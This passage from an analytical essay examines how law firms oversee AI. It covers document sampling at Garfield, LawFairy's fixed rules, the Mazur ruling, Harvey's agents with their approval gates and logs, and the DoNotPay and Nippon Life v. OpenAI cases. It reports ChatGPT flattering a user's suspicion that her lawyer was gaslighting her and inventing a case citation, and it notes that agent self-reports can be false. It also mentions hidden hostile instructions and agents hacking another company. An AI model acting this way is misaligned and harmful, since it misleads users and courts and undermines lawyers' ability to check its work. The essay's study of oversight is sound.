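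The third row shows why a firm should measure how many errors its reviewers catch before it relies on sampling. If a system has a 2.5% error rate, a perfect checker would find no errors in a sample, and so pass the system, only about once in 2,000 attempts. A checker who catches 40% of errors would pass it about once in 20. If she never catches a certain type of error, such as a missing argument, she could read 3,000 documents and learn nothing about how common it is.

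The problem in the fourth row is probably the more serious one in practice. Suppliers update their language models often, and a firm may change its instructions to the model or take on a new kind of case. Young has mentioned housing disrepair claims as a possible next step, and a clean record in debt collection would not carry over to them. Each substantial change means starting the count again, at least for the documents it affects.

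Young also plans to use risk-based rather than random sampling. Reading the riskiest documents is a sensible use of a solicitor's time, because she will find more errors per hour, but it doesn't show how many errors are in the documents she leaves out. If software decides which documents are risky, any error it fails to recognise as a risk will be left among those she doesn't read.

A firm could have solicitors check both the documents its software flags as risky and a random sample of the rest. If the software flagged 1,000 of 10,000 documents, solicitors could read those plus 300 chosen at random from the other 9,000, for a total of 1,300. If they found no errors in the random sample, that would support an error rate below about 1% among the unflagged documents. The 300 should come from different claims where possible, since one wrong fact can spoil every document in the same claim.

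### LawFairy's fixed rules

LawFairy does its checking at a different stage, before anyone uses the system. Its founder, Raj Panasar, had learned to code and was a partner at two large firms before he left in 2021 to build it. He turned immigration law into a series of questions with fixed consequences, which lawyers then checked. A customer answers questions about her job, salary and history, and the software applies the rules, so the same answers always produce the same result. A report on her eligibility for a visa, settlement and citizenship costs £149.

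LawFairy is closer to the old lease-assembly program than to a chatbot. It uses generative AI only for the interface, and rules determine the legal outcome (LawFairy, 2026). Thomas describes LawFairy as delivering legal services entirely through AI, but Panasar prefers not to use the term "AI".

The great advantage is that someone can explain each answer. Panasar told Artificial Lawyer that every outcome traces back to the rule that triggered it (*LawFairy ‘Technology-Only Law Firm’ Gets Regulatory Approval*, 2026). If a customer complains that the software wrongly told her she did not qualify, a lawyer can find the rule, compare it with the law and see whether the software was right. Nobody can do this with a language model, which might give a different answer if asked again.

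The disadvantage is that an error in a rule affects everyone the rule is applied to. Suppose the minimum salary for a visa rises from £40,000 to £42,000 and nobody updates the software. Every applicant who earns £41,000 will then get a report saying that she meets the salary requirement. Each report will include a record of the reasoning, which will accurately show that the software applied the old threshold. A human adviser might make the same mistake, but advisers at other firms would probably not all make it at the same time.

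Traceability helps again once somebody spots the mistake. The firm can correct the rule in one place and, if it has kept its records, search them for every customer whose report relied on that rule. A firm that discovers its language model has sometimes been getting a point wrong may have to reread all the model's work.

Random sampling is less useful here. If a faulty rule affects one customer in 1,000, a sample of 300 reports will miss it about 74% of the time, even though the rule gives every such customer the wrong answer. A better check is to test each rule separately, using invented customers just above and just below each threshold.

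Panasar says that he and others, including immigration lawyers, have tested the system thousands of times, and Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* reports his conclusion that it needs no ongoing supervision. That is reasonable for applying the rules, since a program that applies a rule correctly will keep doing so. The testing is much less convincing as evidence that the rules are still right. Panasar himself points out that settlement periods have doubled, salary thresholds have risen sharply and the official list of job types has changed in ways that affect who qualifies. He adjusts the rules when the law changes, but his public statements don't make clear whether a second lawyer checks each adjustment before it goes live. They should, because one mistake in an adjustment could affect every customer.

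Two other kinds of error could get through even if every rule is correct. The rules may lack an exception that nobody thought to include, and the record wouldn't reveal this because it shows only the rules the software applied. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, raised this with Thomas, and also worried about complaints where no individual lawyer exercised any judgement. LawFairy responds that it passes cases to a human when they depend on credibility or on weighing someone's right to family life. That works when the software can recognise such a case. The customer may also misunderstand a question, and the software will then apply the rules to incorrect facts.

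There are two LawFairy companies. LawFairy Services Limited is the regulated law firm. LawFairy Limited, which the SRA does not regulate, develops the technology and licenses it to the firm. The firm is therefore answerable to its customers for rules that another company maintains. This may make little practical difference while Panasar is behind both the rules and the firm, but it would matter more if the firm lost the ability to inspect or change what it was selling.

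### *Mazur* and delegation to software

The SRA's approval did not settle whether a solicitor may let software start court cases that the solicitor has not looked at. A dispute about a human employee nearly settled it.

The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys hired a second firm to recover more than £50,000 in fees that it said two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, owed. Peter Middleton, who ran commercial litigation at the second firm but had no practising certificate, issued the claim online and signed the document setting out its details. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, objected that he was breaking the law. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only an authorised or exempt person may "carry on" the conduct of litigation, and anyone else who does so risks up to two years in prison.

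In September 2025, the High Court held that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. The ruling alarmed much of the profession, because firms had for generations let experienced clerks issue routine claims. It also raised questions about Garfield. Young replied that his software is not a "person" under the Act and so cannot conduct litigation, and that a solicitor checked every document.

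The Court of Appeal reversed the High Court in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* on 31 March 2026. Sir Colin Birss, who had praised Garfield in 2024 as the kind of technology that could widen access to justice, gave the main judgment. He held that the "conduct of litigation" in the Act means the tasks, such as issuing a claim, and that to "carry on" that conduct means to direct it, control it and take responsibility for it. A clerk may therefore perform any of the tasks on a solicitor's behalf, as long as the solicitor keeps the responsibility, because the solicitor is then carrying on the litigation.

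The solicitor must still supervise properly, and regulators decide what that requires. Some work will need approval in advance. For routine work, Birss thought it might be enough to meet the clerk regularly and "to sample their work".

The Law Society, which represents solicitors, had at first argued that a solicitor must approve every claim before a clerk issues it. But the SRA accepted that clerks could issue simple debt claims without a solicitor knowing about each one, if they followed detailed flow charts setting out what to do and when to ask for help. The Law Society then adopted the same position. Such a flow chart is similar to a computer program, and Garfield also handles simple debt claims.

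This reasoning extends fairly naturally to software. If the legal test is who directs the work and takes responsibility for it, it should make no difference whether a clerk or a program fills in the form. Lady Justice Andrews, who agreed with Birss, framed the question as whether the unauthorised person is "in truth" acting on behalf of the authorised one. One could ask the same about a program by looking at whether the solicitor can set its limits, see what it is doing and stop it.

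But the court was ruling on delegation to people, and some of what makes that safe is missing with software. A clerk can mention at a meeting that something about a case seemed odd. The SRA can make rules for a law firm's employees, who have jobs to lose. If software is not a person, as Young argues, his software cannot commit the offence, but it is also not strictly covered by a ruling about delegation to unauthorised persons. If a solicitor only lent his name to a program he did not control, it is unclear who, if anyone, would be committing the offence.

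According to the law firm CMS, the Law Society urged the SRA before the appeal to clarify how *Mazur* applied to AI in litigation. CMS advised firms in the meantime to leave decisions such as issuing a claim to authorised solicitors. After the appeal, the Law Society said in *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* that regulators would need to give further guidance on supervision.

The ruling affects only part of these firms' work. The parties to the appeal did not dispute that work done before a claim begins is unlikely to count as the conduct of litigation, so Garfield's chaser letters and letters before action are probably not covered. LawFairy's eligibility reports are not litigation either. For most of the documents, the SRA's general rules on competence and supervision therefore determine how little a solicitor may read.

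### Answering for documents nobody has read

Regulation allows a named solicitor to be responsible for any number of unread documents. The SRA has said Garfield's solicitors are responsible for all of its outputs, and under its August 2026 warning notice, relying on what an AI produced is not a suitable defence, as Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026) reports. A customer who loses money because of a bad letter can complain about a regulated and insured firm, unlike someone who got the same letter from a general-purpose chatbot.

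A solicitor who did not read a letter cannot say why he thought it was correct, but he can say what tests the system passed, how many documents he sampled, how good his checkers are and what he did when they found a mistake. That will satisfy a regulator who wants to know whether the firm was careful. A debtor who wants to know why the letter demanded £900 instead of £600 will need the records for that letter, so a firm that only samples its letters has more reason to keep complete records than a firm that reads them all.

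The model also depends on who the named solicitor is. Young co-founded Garfield, runs it, helped design the product and is its compliance officer. He can switch the product off, so he is in no danger of becoming a moral crumple zone. A salaried compliance officer at a larger firm might become one if her employer expected her to vouch for 100,000 letters a year without giving her the staff to sample them or the authority to stop them.

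Young's position has the opposite weakness, because he decides how much checking is enough and is also an owner of the business, which will earn more if it checks less. His caution so far counts in his favour, since he said in 2025 that he would move to sampling and a year later apparently still had a lawyer checking the AI's drafts. But the public has to rely on his own account of that. The SRA said it would monitor the firm closely. It could ask Garfield to tell it before sampling begins, and then to report how many documents it samples, how it chooses them, what share of planted errors its reviewers catch and when it last changed the model.

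## Legal AI agents: many steps with few human checks

A solicitor who picks one of Garfield's letters for her sample can compare it with the unpaid invoice in a couple of minutes. Law firms have started to give AI agents much longer jobs, such as reading every contract of a company a client wants to buy. The agent chooses which documents to open, carries its notes from one step to the next and produces a report. A lawyer who checks only the report has to guess at the earlier steps.

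The main example here is Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms and corporate legal departments. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) puts Harvey's valuation at $11 billion. Nearly everything public about how its agents work comes from the company.

### What the lawyer hands over

Harvey's *Long Horizon Agents*, a help page for customers, describes the software's longest jobs. A lawyer might tell the software to review all the contracts in a data room (the online folder where a seller puts documents for possible buyers), extract the key terms and write a memo on the firm's template. The software makes a plan, searches the firm's document store and produces Word, PowerPoint or Excel files. The lawyer can start several jobs at once, ask for an email when each one finishes and close the program.

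Harvey co-founder Gabe Pereyra writes in *Long Horizon Agents and Ethical Walls* (2026) that an agent can process hundreds of documents in minutes. He also describes agents that follow a matter for weeks by storing what they found in earlier sessions. Harvey does not publish typical running times for its agents.

Harvey gives conflicting accounts of when the lawyer approves the work. In *Two Types of Legal Work. One Agentic Platform* (Ingraham, 2026), the lawyer reviews and edits the plan before the agent starts. According to the help page, the software starts by itself unless the lawyer asks to see the plan first. Yet under a question about trusting the results, the same page reads "you approve the plan before work starts". The agent is supposed to stop and ask about anything ambiguous, but the lawyer can skip the question and let the software choose. She may therefore approve nothing until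 the report arrives.

Harvey's *Scheduling Custom Agents* describes agents that start at set times without any input from a user, for jobs such as compliance checks and tracking contractual obligations.

Harvey is stricter about email. According to its security page, updated in June 2026, the software can search a lawyer's Outlook mailbox but cannot forward, delete or change anything in it. It can save a draft reply once the lawyer has approved the text. Harvey tells customers elsewhere that nothing goes out until they send it themselves. The security page's promise that the software "will never send without an explicit user request" could mean that it sends when asked, but this is probably just loose wording. Harvey's *Introducing Agent Builder* (2026) mentions that an agent can ask the user to confirm before it edits documents directly.

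Thomson Reuters' rival product, CoCounsel, also leaves sending to the lawyer. According to the instructions in *Draft send emails with CoCounsel for Outlook*, she selects the email to answer, types some guidance and chooses a tone and length. The software then writes a draft, which she should always review before sending. She is present throughout and has just read the email she is answering, so she is well placed to notice a mistake. However, this one small feature is a poor basis for comparing the two products as a whole.

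### Company figures and independent evidence

Harvey claimed more than 400,000 agentic queries a day in March 2026 and more than 700,000 tasks a day in April. Its product page, *Delegate the Work. Own the Judgment*, still gave 700,000 in late November, so either use had stopped growing or Harvey had not updated the page. Harvey does not define a task in either place, so a task could be anything from a full review of a data room to one edited paragraph.

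Harvey's *Four Questions to Evaluate Your Firm’s Agent Governance* (2026) cites RSGI research in which 68% of law firms and in-house legal teams were deploying AI agents. More than one in five law firms had at least 50 in use. These figures cover agents in general, and firms may use "agent" for simple software.

There is less independent evidence. The *Guide for Using Generative AI in the Legal Sector* (2026) from Singapore's Ministry of Law lists Harvey among the tools that Rajah & Tann, a large Singapore firm, allows its lawyers to use, but does not mention whether they use its agents. In a sympathetic essay for Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, the two writers admit that neither has tried the product and that they cannot vouch for it. It is fair to conclude that large firms use Harvey, but there is no public data on how often its agents do long jobs for clients or how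 often they get them wrong.

### How the engineers stepped back

In early 2025, Harvey's engineers still set the order of the work. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey To Roll Out Agentic Workflows* (2025) describes software that followed a structured set of steps for each kind of task. Harvey planned to compare the software's results directly with those of human lawyers. If a step that extracted renewal dates kept failing, an engineer could test that step separately and fix it.

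By November 2025, Harvey had rebuilt its main product, Assistant. Its *3 Principles That Helped us Scale Agent Development* (2025) describes a move from prompts and "bespoke orchestration", the code that controls what the language model does next, to a fully agentic system. ZenML's *Scaling Agent Based Architecture for Legal AI Assistant* summarises the new design, in which each team of engineers supplies a bundle of tools, such as for searching or drafting, and partly controls the model's general instructions. The model selects which tools to use. Four teams could now add features, up from one, and the tools could combine in ways that no team had planned.

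Harvey requires each new feature to pass tests, which it calls eval gates, before release. The tests use a leave-one-out method, which usually means removing one component at a time to see how the results change. They can show an engineer that a new drafting tool has made searches worse, but not why an agent opened one contract and ignored another in a customer's deal.

AI models also do much of the grading. In May 2026, Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark, which has more than 1,200 test tasks in 24 areas of law. Experts wrote more than 75,000 marking criteria for it, or about 60 per task. According to *Don't Train the Model*, each task comes with a closed set of documents and asks for a concrete piece of work, such as a due diligence memo, which a language model marks against the criteria. This improves on earlier tests, which Harvey describes as covering only short tasks, such as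 answering a question about a contract.

Harvey has also tried automating the improvements. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Drives Legal Agent Learning Via ‘Harness Engineering’* (2026) reports an experiment on 12 tasks, including reviewing a lease and drafting a complaint. The "harness" is everything around the language model, such as its tools, instructions and working files. According to *The Missing Layer in Enterprise AI Agents*, the loop worked like this:

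1. An agent attempted the task.
2. A language model marked the result against a detailed rubric and wrote feedback.
3. A second agent, built for programming, grouped the failures and guessed which changes to the harness would help.
4. It made those changes.

People still chose the tasks, and the loop depended on a rubric, so they kept some control over what counted as good work. But an engineer who relies on such a loop may not have written the change that raised the score, and perhaps never read it closely.

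Anthropic's *Harness design long running apps*, which is about programming and web design, warns that a language model tends to mark other models' work generously. Making a separate marking model more sceptical turned out to be much easier than making a model criticise its own work, so engineers can reduce the problem. However, they cannot supply a rubric for a live deal, because writing one requires somebody to know already what a good answer contains, and clients pay for due diligence to find that out.

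Customers now build agents too. In May, Harvey (2026) announced more than 500 ready-made agents and said it had tested them for accuracy and relevance. Harvey's *Agent Builder v2* lets customers edit them using plain English. In its main example, a senior associate takes a due diligence template, adds her firm's checklist and shares the result with her team. A junior associate then enters the data room link and deal type, and the agent works through the documents "without stopping for input at every step".

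Once the senior associate changes the instructions, her agent is no longer quite the one Harvey tested. Harvey's *Workflow Permissions and Sharing in Workflow Builder* describes how a firm can require an administrator to approve a custom workflow before others use it. The administrator can check that the instructions look sensible, but would have to run the agent on an old deal where the firm already knows the answers to find out whether it works.

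People therefore still make most of the decisions that shape the agent. Harvey's engineers choose the tools, the test tasks and the release date. The law firm decides who may use the agent and which document stores it can search. The senior associate writes the instructions, and the junior associate makes the request and can sometimes choose the language model. If the report is wrong, each of them can explain their own part, but none can say from their own knowledge why the agent opened one file and ignored another, because none of them made that choice.

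### One wrong contract

Suppose a client wants to buy a packaging company whose largest customer is a supermarket. A 2021 contract requires the supermarket to keep buying from the company until 2030, but a 2024 amendment lets the supermarket end the contract if the company changes hands. The seller filed the contract under major contracts and the amendment under correspondence, and the agent finds only the contract.

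| Step | What the software does | What could still reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Opens the 2021 contract but not the amendment | Comparing the files it opened with the full data room |
| Summary | Correctly summarises the 2021 contract | The contract's date, if the summary keeps it |
| Table | Enters "No" under "Can the customer leave after a sale?", among 200 contracts | The source, for a reader who opens it and wonders about later changes |
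| Report | States that no major customer can leave because of the sale | Nothing in the text |
| Email | Drafts a message to the client that repeats this | Nothing in the text |

The error becomes very hard to see once the summary turns into a "No" in the table. In the report the lawyer reads, the sentence about major customers looks the same as it would if it were true. She approves and sends the email, the client pays full price, and the supermarket leaves.

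Checking the citation might make her more confident in the summary, because Harvey promises a citation for every claim and this one would lead to a genuine contract that supports the summary exactly. To catch the error, she would need to know that the amendment existed or search the data room again. The software made only one mistake, at the start, and every later step correctly used the material it received.

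A junior associate could also have missed the amendment. But Pereyra estimates that a junior reviews 30 to 50 documents a day, slowly enough for a supervising partner to check the work along the way. The partner can also ask the junior where she looked. If an agent stores its mistaken finding and uses it a week later to draft the purchase contract, the contract will repeat the mistake, and its reader may never have seen the document where the mistake first appeared.

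Such mistakes are more likely in longer jobs. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the software gets each one right 99% of the time, and a mistake in one step doesn't make others more likely. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. For 100 steps it falls to about 37%. To get all 20 steps right 99% of the time, the software would have to get each one right about 99.95% of the time.

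These figures illustrate the effect and do not estimate Harvey's error rate. Many mistakes are harmless, and an agent can sometimes correct an earlier one. Mistakes also tend to cluster in messy data rooms, as they do in difficult briefs, so more jobs would have no mistakes than if they were spread evenly.

### Permissions

One proposed safeguard is to restrict what an agent can reach. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing those restrictions outside the language model. A model may ignore an instruction not to send email, but it cannot send email without a connection to a mail server. Such restrictions also protect against hostile instructions hidden in a document or message. Harvey uses this approach for Outlook, where its tools can only read the mailbox, so a malicious email cannot make the software change it.

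Nannini and colleagues consider it the maker's basic task to list all of the agent's outside actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. That list could be quite short for a due diligence agent, which might read one data room, write to one folder and draft emails. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* adds that an agent's access should end as soon as its task does. Harvey similarly gives the agents that help its own engineers short-lived access to code and no power to change the core system directly.

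Law firms have a special reason to want narrow permissions, because a firm may act for a buyer in one deal and for the buyer's competitor in another. It uses "ethical walls" to stop confidential information passing between the two teams. Pereyra warns that an agent can breach a wall by opening a file, even if no lawyer sees the result. He wants each agent confined to one client matter and designed to "fail closed", meaning it skips a document and reports the problem when it cannot confirm it has permission.

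Products from his company, Harvey, do not fully meet that standard. Pereyra tells firms to ask whether an agent can reach only one matter or everything its user can see. According to Harvey's help page, agents can use whatever the user is authorised to use, which seems to mean everything the user can see. Firms with ethical walls must tag each query with a matter, but emails carry no such tag, so a search of a lawyer's inbox may bring up messages from her other cases.

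Even perfect permissions would not have prevented the packaging error, since the agent was allowed to read the 2021 contract. Failing closed could cause a similar error. If the agent skipped the amendment because its access rights were unclear, the report would be wrong unless somebody read the warning and opened the file.

### Approval gates

An approval gate stops the software from continuing until a named person agrees. California's bar already expects one before an agent files anything or communicates with a court. In *Four Questions*, Harvey suggests lawyer review before an agent sends anything outside the firm, updates official records, finalises a document or does anything with legal consequences. These are sensible places for a gate, because recalling an email or withdrawing a signed contract is much harder than correcting a draft.

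Harvey's agent does not send email, and that limit is a gate as long as the customer cannot switch it off. Its optional plan review is not a gate, because the agent will start without it. Cassidy's *Agent connector* shows that the difference may be a single menu setting. Cassidy sells agents to businesses in general, and its customers can set the power to send email to "Disabled", "Ask every time" or "Always allow". The default is "Disabled", but someone who tires of approving messages can remove the gate by choosing "Always allow".

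Gates that depend on the agent's own judgement are even weaker. In Ingraham's account, the agent records minor decisions and pauses over important ones, such as any that would materially change the direction of the work. In the packaging case, the agent had no apparent decision to pause over. It found a contract that matched its search but missed the amendment, so it could not recognise the amendment as important.

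A human check just before the email is sent also comes too late to help much, because the approving lawyer sees a clear sentence and a valid citation. A check straight after the search would be more useful. The agent could list the 200 contracts with their dates and known amendments before summarising anything, and an associate who knew the deal could review the list and might well ask why the most important contract was so old.

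An early check can be worthwhile without being very thorough. In the 20-step example, suppose a lawyer checks after step ten and corrects 80% of the jobs that have gone wrong by then. About 89% of jobs would then finish without a mistake, up from 82%. A lawyer who checks only the final report would have to correct about 38% of the faulty jobs to get the same result. That is a smaller share, but many of the mistakes would no longer be visible to her.

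### Action records

If the supermarket leaves, the client will want to know how the report came to be wrong. Harvey promises on its product page that "every step is logged", but the audit log for Outlook records only who searched, the type of operation, when it took place and whether it worked. It leaves out the contents of emails and the AI's reasoning and output.

Those are kept in the customer's own storage, where each email copied into a conversation is lost when someone deletes the conversation or it expires under the firm's retention policy. Two years later, the firm might be able to show that the agent opened an email but not how the agent used it. A firm can avoid this by keeping the full record of a job for as long as the client could sue, though storing so much confidential material carries its own risks.

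An agent's own account may also be false, as when the program in *Cork v Smith* wrongly named Lawyer A as the source of the invented quotation. The systems that the agent uses can keep a more reliable record. A document store can log each file the agent opens, a mail server each message it sends, and a court's filing system each document it submits. In the packaging case, the data room's log would show that the agent opened the 2021 contract but not the amendment.

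That would establish what happened at the search step but not how the agent used a file after opening it, so an investigator would need both records. A log can help prevent an error only if someone checks it in time. A firm could use ordinary software to compare the files opened with the files in the data room and list any the agent didn't open before a lawyer approves the report. Harvey already shows the lawyer which sources the agent used, but a list of unopened files would help more here.

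In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go much further, proposing an independent register that ties each agent to an identified legal person and software that checks each action against the agent's legal terms as it happens. They argue that an organisation's own controls can limit what its agent reaches but cannot establish whose legal authority it acts on. They list empirical testing as an open question. The register would add little for an agent that works inside one law firm, because the firm is plainly responsible for it. It could matter more if a buyer's agent negotiated directly with a seller's and each firm later disputed what its own agent had authority to agree to.

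### Singapore's risk-based review

Singapore's guide, published on 6 March 2026, advises firms to match lawyers' oversight of AI to the nature and risk of the task, and a diagram suggests how. The guide is not binding and has no section specifically on agents. Work that needs legal judgement should have a human in the loop, with a lawyer checking the facts, citations and reasoning before using it. Lower-risk work can have a human on the loop if its results are easy to reverse or correct, in which case supervisory checks or "structured sampling" are acceptable.

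Checking a sample of outputs, as the diagram suggests, is a practical use of limited time and more honest than asking lawyers to read everything. But the text beside the diagram requires lawyers to ensure that any AI output is correct and fit for purpose before they use it in legal work. They cannot do that for outputs they did not sample, so a firm that follows the diagram may not meet that requirement.

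Agents also complicate the sorting. The diagram's examples group document and contract review with scheduling and routine client updates, while legal advice goes with court submissions. A due diligence job includes both contract review and legal advice. If a firm samples the 200 contract summaries and has a partner read the final advice closely, the packaging error enters in the summaries, which get the lighter check, and the partner can't see it in the advice.

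A better rule would base the level of review for each early step on the most serious use of its result. The supermarket contract could determine the price of the company, so a lawyer should read it and search for amendments herself, while the office cleaning contract can go into the sample. The agent could help sort the contracts by value, but a person who understands the business should check the order.

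Under the guide's sample staff policy, employees must also keep their prompts and a list of references when AI supplies a significant part of their work. That would be a good record of a chatbot conversation, but an agent's prompt may be a single sentence, so the firm would also have to save the log of the job.

### When there is too much to approve

The usual objection to requiring human approval is that it becomes routine clicking. Suppose a lawyer supervises ten agents and each stops for approval 12 times a day. Spending five minutes on each of the 120 requests would take her ten hours. She will click faster than that, and automation bias will make her more likely to approve requests without checking them, so the firm will have 120 recorded approvals but very little review.

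If most of the gates were removed and each agent stopped only once a day, before work left the firm, she could spend half an hour on each request and finish in five hours. But she would be reading final reports, where errors like the missing amendment are hardest to find. A firm therefore also needs a few early gates, which means its lawyers will supervise fewer agents.

Harvey suggests doing more of the supervision beforehand, by deciding what an agent can access, what it may do alone and who can publish it. This reduces the clicking and leaves the decisions to people with time to think about them, but everyone else then depends on those decisions. If the senior associate's template doesn't tell the agent to look for amendments, every deal that uses the template has the same weakness. LawFairy's fixed rules carry a similar risk, but its lawyers can find the faulty rule and trace the customers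 it affected. The template's effects are harder to trace, because the agent might miss the amendment in one deal and happen to find it in the next.

The objection about volume is harder to answer. Harvey invites lawyers to hand off "one task or ten", and Pereyra himself accepts that a supervising lawyer cannot review every document an agent retrieves or every step in its reasoning. An agent can process 300 documents in minutes, but a junior rereading 40 a day would need seven and a half working days. If the firm doesn't pay for that rereading, which would use up most of the saving, the supervising lawyer is answerable for work she has mostly not seen.

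None of these documents suggests how many agents one lawyer can supervise. A firm could test this by planting errors in practice data rooms, such as superseded contracts, and giving its lawyers different numbers of agents to run. If they caught eight of ten errors with two agents each but only three of ten with eight, the firm would have good reason to assign each lawyer well under eight agents.

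## DoNotPay and the liability of companies that make legal AI

If a supervising lawyer cannot check most of an agent's work, perhaps the company that built the agent should answer for its mistakes. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, required DoNotPay, a company that sold legal software directly to consumers, to pay $193,000. The case was about how DoNotPay advertised the software, so it did not settle who pays when legal software gives bad advice.

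### What the robot lawyer did

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer," charged $36 every two months, and claimed that customers could sue anyone at the press of a button. For a broken contract, its website promised an "ironclad" demand letter tailored to the customer's case and warned against "iffy" templates. The website also quoted praise from the Los Angeles Times that came from a high-school student's opinion piece, on a part of the paper's site where young people post their own work.

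The product was much more modest. A customer who wanted to sue someone for assault typed a short phrase about what had happened. The chatbot invited questions or concerns but answered everything she typed with instructions for updating her profile. She received a half-page letter containing her phrase, a demand for money and a warning that refusing to settle could be expensive. Another feature supposedly checked a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address.

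DoNotPay's software combined a language-processing model, a chatbot and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The FTC alleged that nobody had trained any of it on a comprehensive and current body of American law. The agency also alleged that employees had not tested the documents and advice that most of the legal features produced, and that the company had never hired a lawyer to test them.

The State Bar of California had already tried to stop the advertising. It opened an investigation in November 2021, and DoNotPay's chief executive promised two months later to drop the "robot lawyer" claim. In June 2023 the bar sent a cease-and-desist notice for practising law without a licence. DoNotPay replied the same day that it had removed "robot lawyer" from its website and social media, but the FTC still found the phrase in Apple's and Google's app stores that November.

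### An order about advertising

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of 14 January 2025, it had to pay $193,000, which the FTC can use for refunds. That would cover about 5,400 two-month subscriptions. DoNotPay also had to email everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, with "False Advertising Case" in the subject line.

DoNotPay may no longer claim that its service works like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence, meaning tests or studies that qualified people have carried out objectively using methods the profession accepts. The FTC told people who commented on the draft that the restriction covers any professional service, so DoNotPay would also need such evidence to claim that a service works like a human accountant.

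Both of the FTC's charges concerned false or unsupported advertising. The agency did not have to prove that anyone had lost a case, and it did not determine how many letters were defective or what the people who sent them had lost. A customer who lost a good claim because of a bad letter might get back some of her subscription fee, but the order gives her nothing for the claim. Under the order, DoNotPay could also keep selling the half-page letter without testing its product or hiring lawyers, as long as it described the letter accurately.

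Advertising law has a big advantage over a lawsuit by a customer, because a regulator can act without tracing anyone's loss to a particular answer. Regulators could also apply it to products sold to lawyers, for example by making LexisNexis back up its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations". But LexisNexis could reply that it had promised only working links to real cases, and an answer with such links can still be wrong.

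Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, a much larger company than DoNotPay, under consumer law on 14 October 2026, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. The suits do not concern legal advice, but if the states win, AI makers will have more reason to be careful about what they promise.

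### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Nippon Life, an American insurance company with a Japanese parent, is trying a more ambitious argument. In a complaint filed in federal court in Chicago on 4 March, it accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence (Nippon Life, 2026). Nippon Life was the opposing party in the case of the person who took ChatGPT's advice.

Graciela Dela Torre claimed long-term disability benefits under her employer's policy with Nippon Life. The insurer stopped paying in 2021, and she sued. In January 2024 she settled and gave up all her claims under the policy. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case. He told her that she had signed a release and that the court had closed the case permanently.

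According to Nippon Life, Dela Torre gave her lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT's answer was yes. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, on the grounds that her former lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had not known some of the terms. The judge denied the motion in February 2025 because second thoughts were not a valid reason to reopen the case.

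By then Dela Torre had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to it. Nippon Life says ChatGPT wrote or helped write about 30 more filings in the first case and nearly 60 in the second. One cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a nonexistent case presented as a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina. When someone acting for Nippon Life asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, it produced the same citation and a summary.

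The complaint contains three claims:

| Claim | What Nippon Life has to show | OpenAI's main answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it | ChatGPT predicts words and cannot know or intend anything |
| Abuse of process | Dela Torre used the court for an improper purpose and OpenAI knowingly helped | The same |
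| Unlicensed practice of law | OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence | ChatGPT is not a person and uses no legal knowledge or skill |

Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and a permanent order stopping OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes its argument that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so. OpenAI also argued that it was up to the judge in her own cases to decide whether her arguments were appropriate, and that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. That agreement might be a good answer to a claim by Dela Torre, but Nippon Life was never a party to it.

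Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for promoting ChatGPT as a serious help to people without lawyers while describing it to the court as a word predictor. These positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, since a pocket calculator is useful without knowing any mathematics. OpenAI's argument has a different weakness, because Nippon Life is suing the company rather than the software, and the company's employees can know and intend things.

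Nippon Life still has to connect those employees to Dela Torre. It points to OpenAI's monitoring of chats, but the complaint describes the monitoring only in general terms and doesn't identify anyone who read her chats. Nippon Life also argues that the way OpenAI trained the model shows its intent. The training may show that OpenAI wanted people to keep using ChatGPT, but that is very different from wanting one customer to break a settlement.

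Kalish reports that Nippon Life has since tried to show that AI can have something like intent. The insurer cited legal scholars who found that AI agents persist and adapt in ways the law usually associates with intent. It also cited OpenAI's report on agents that hacked into another company, Hugging Face, which described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal. OpenAI replies that persistence is not enough and that the AI must have desired the result. The behavior of a swarm of agents in a 2026 hacking test is weak evidence about a chatbot that was answering one woman's questions in early 2025.

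The insurer's own chronology also weakens its claim that OpenAI induced the breach. Dela Torre told her lawyer on 3 January 2025 that she wanted to reopen the settlement, and the chats allegedly began only around 7 January. Nippon Life attributes her later filings to anger and a desire for revenge, which helps it prove that she abused the court process but makes OpenAI look less like the cause. Its argument about the number of filings is more convincing. Dela Torre had no legal training and said she had injured hands, so she probably could not have filed so many papers without ChatGPT.

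### Who was practising law?

The licensing claim does not depend on inducement, but Nippon Life may have based it on the wrong statute. According to Kalish, Illinois has a nineteenth-century law that bars unlicensed persons from practising law and a 1917 law that bars corporations from providing legal services. The 1917 law seems the obvious one to use against a company, but Nippon Life relied on the older one, so OpenAI can dispute whether ChatGPT is a "person".

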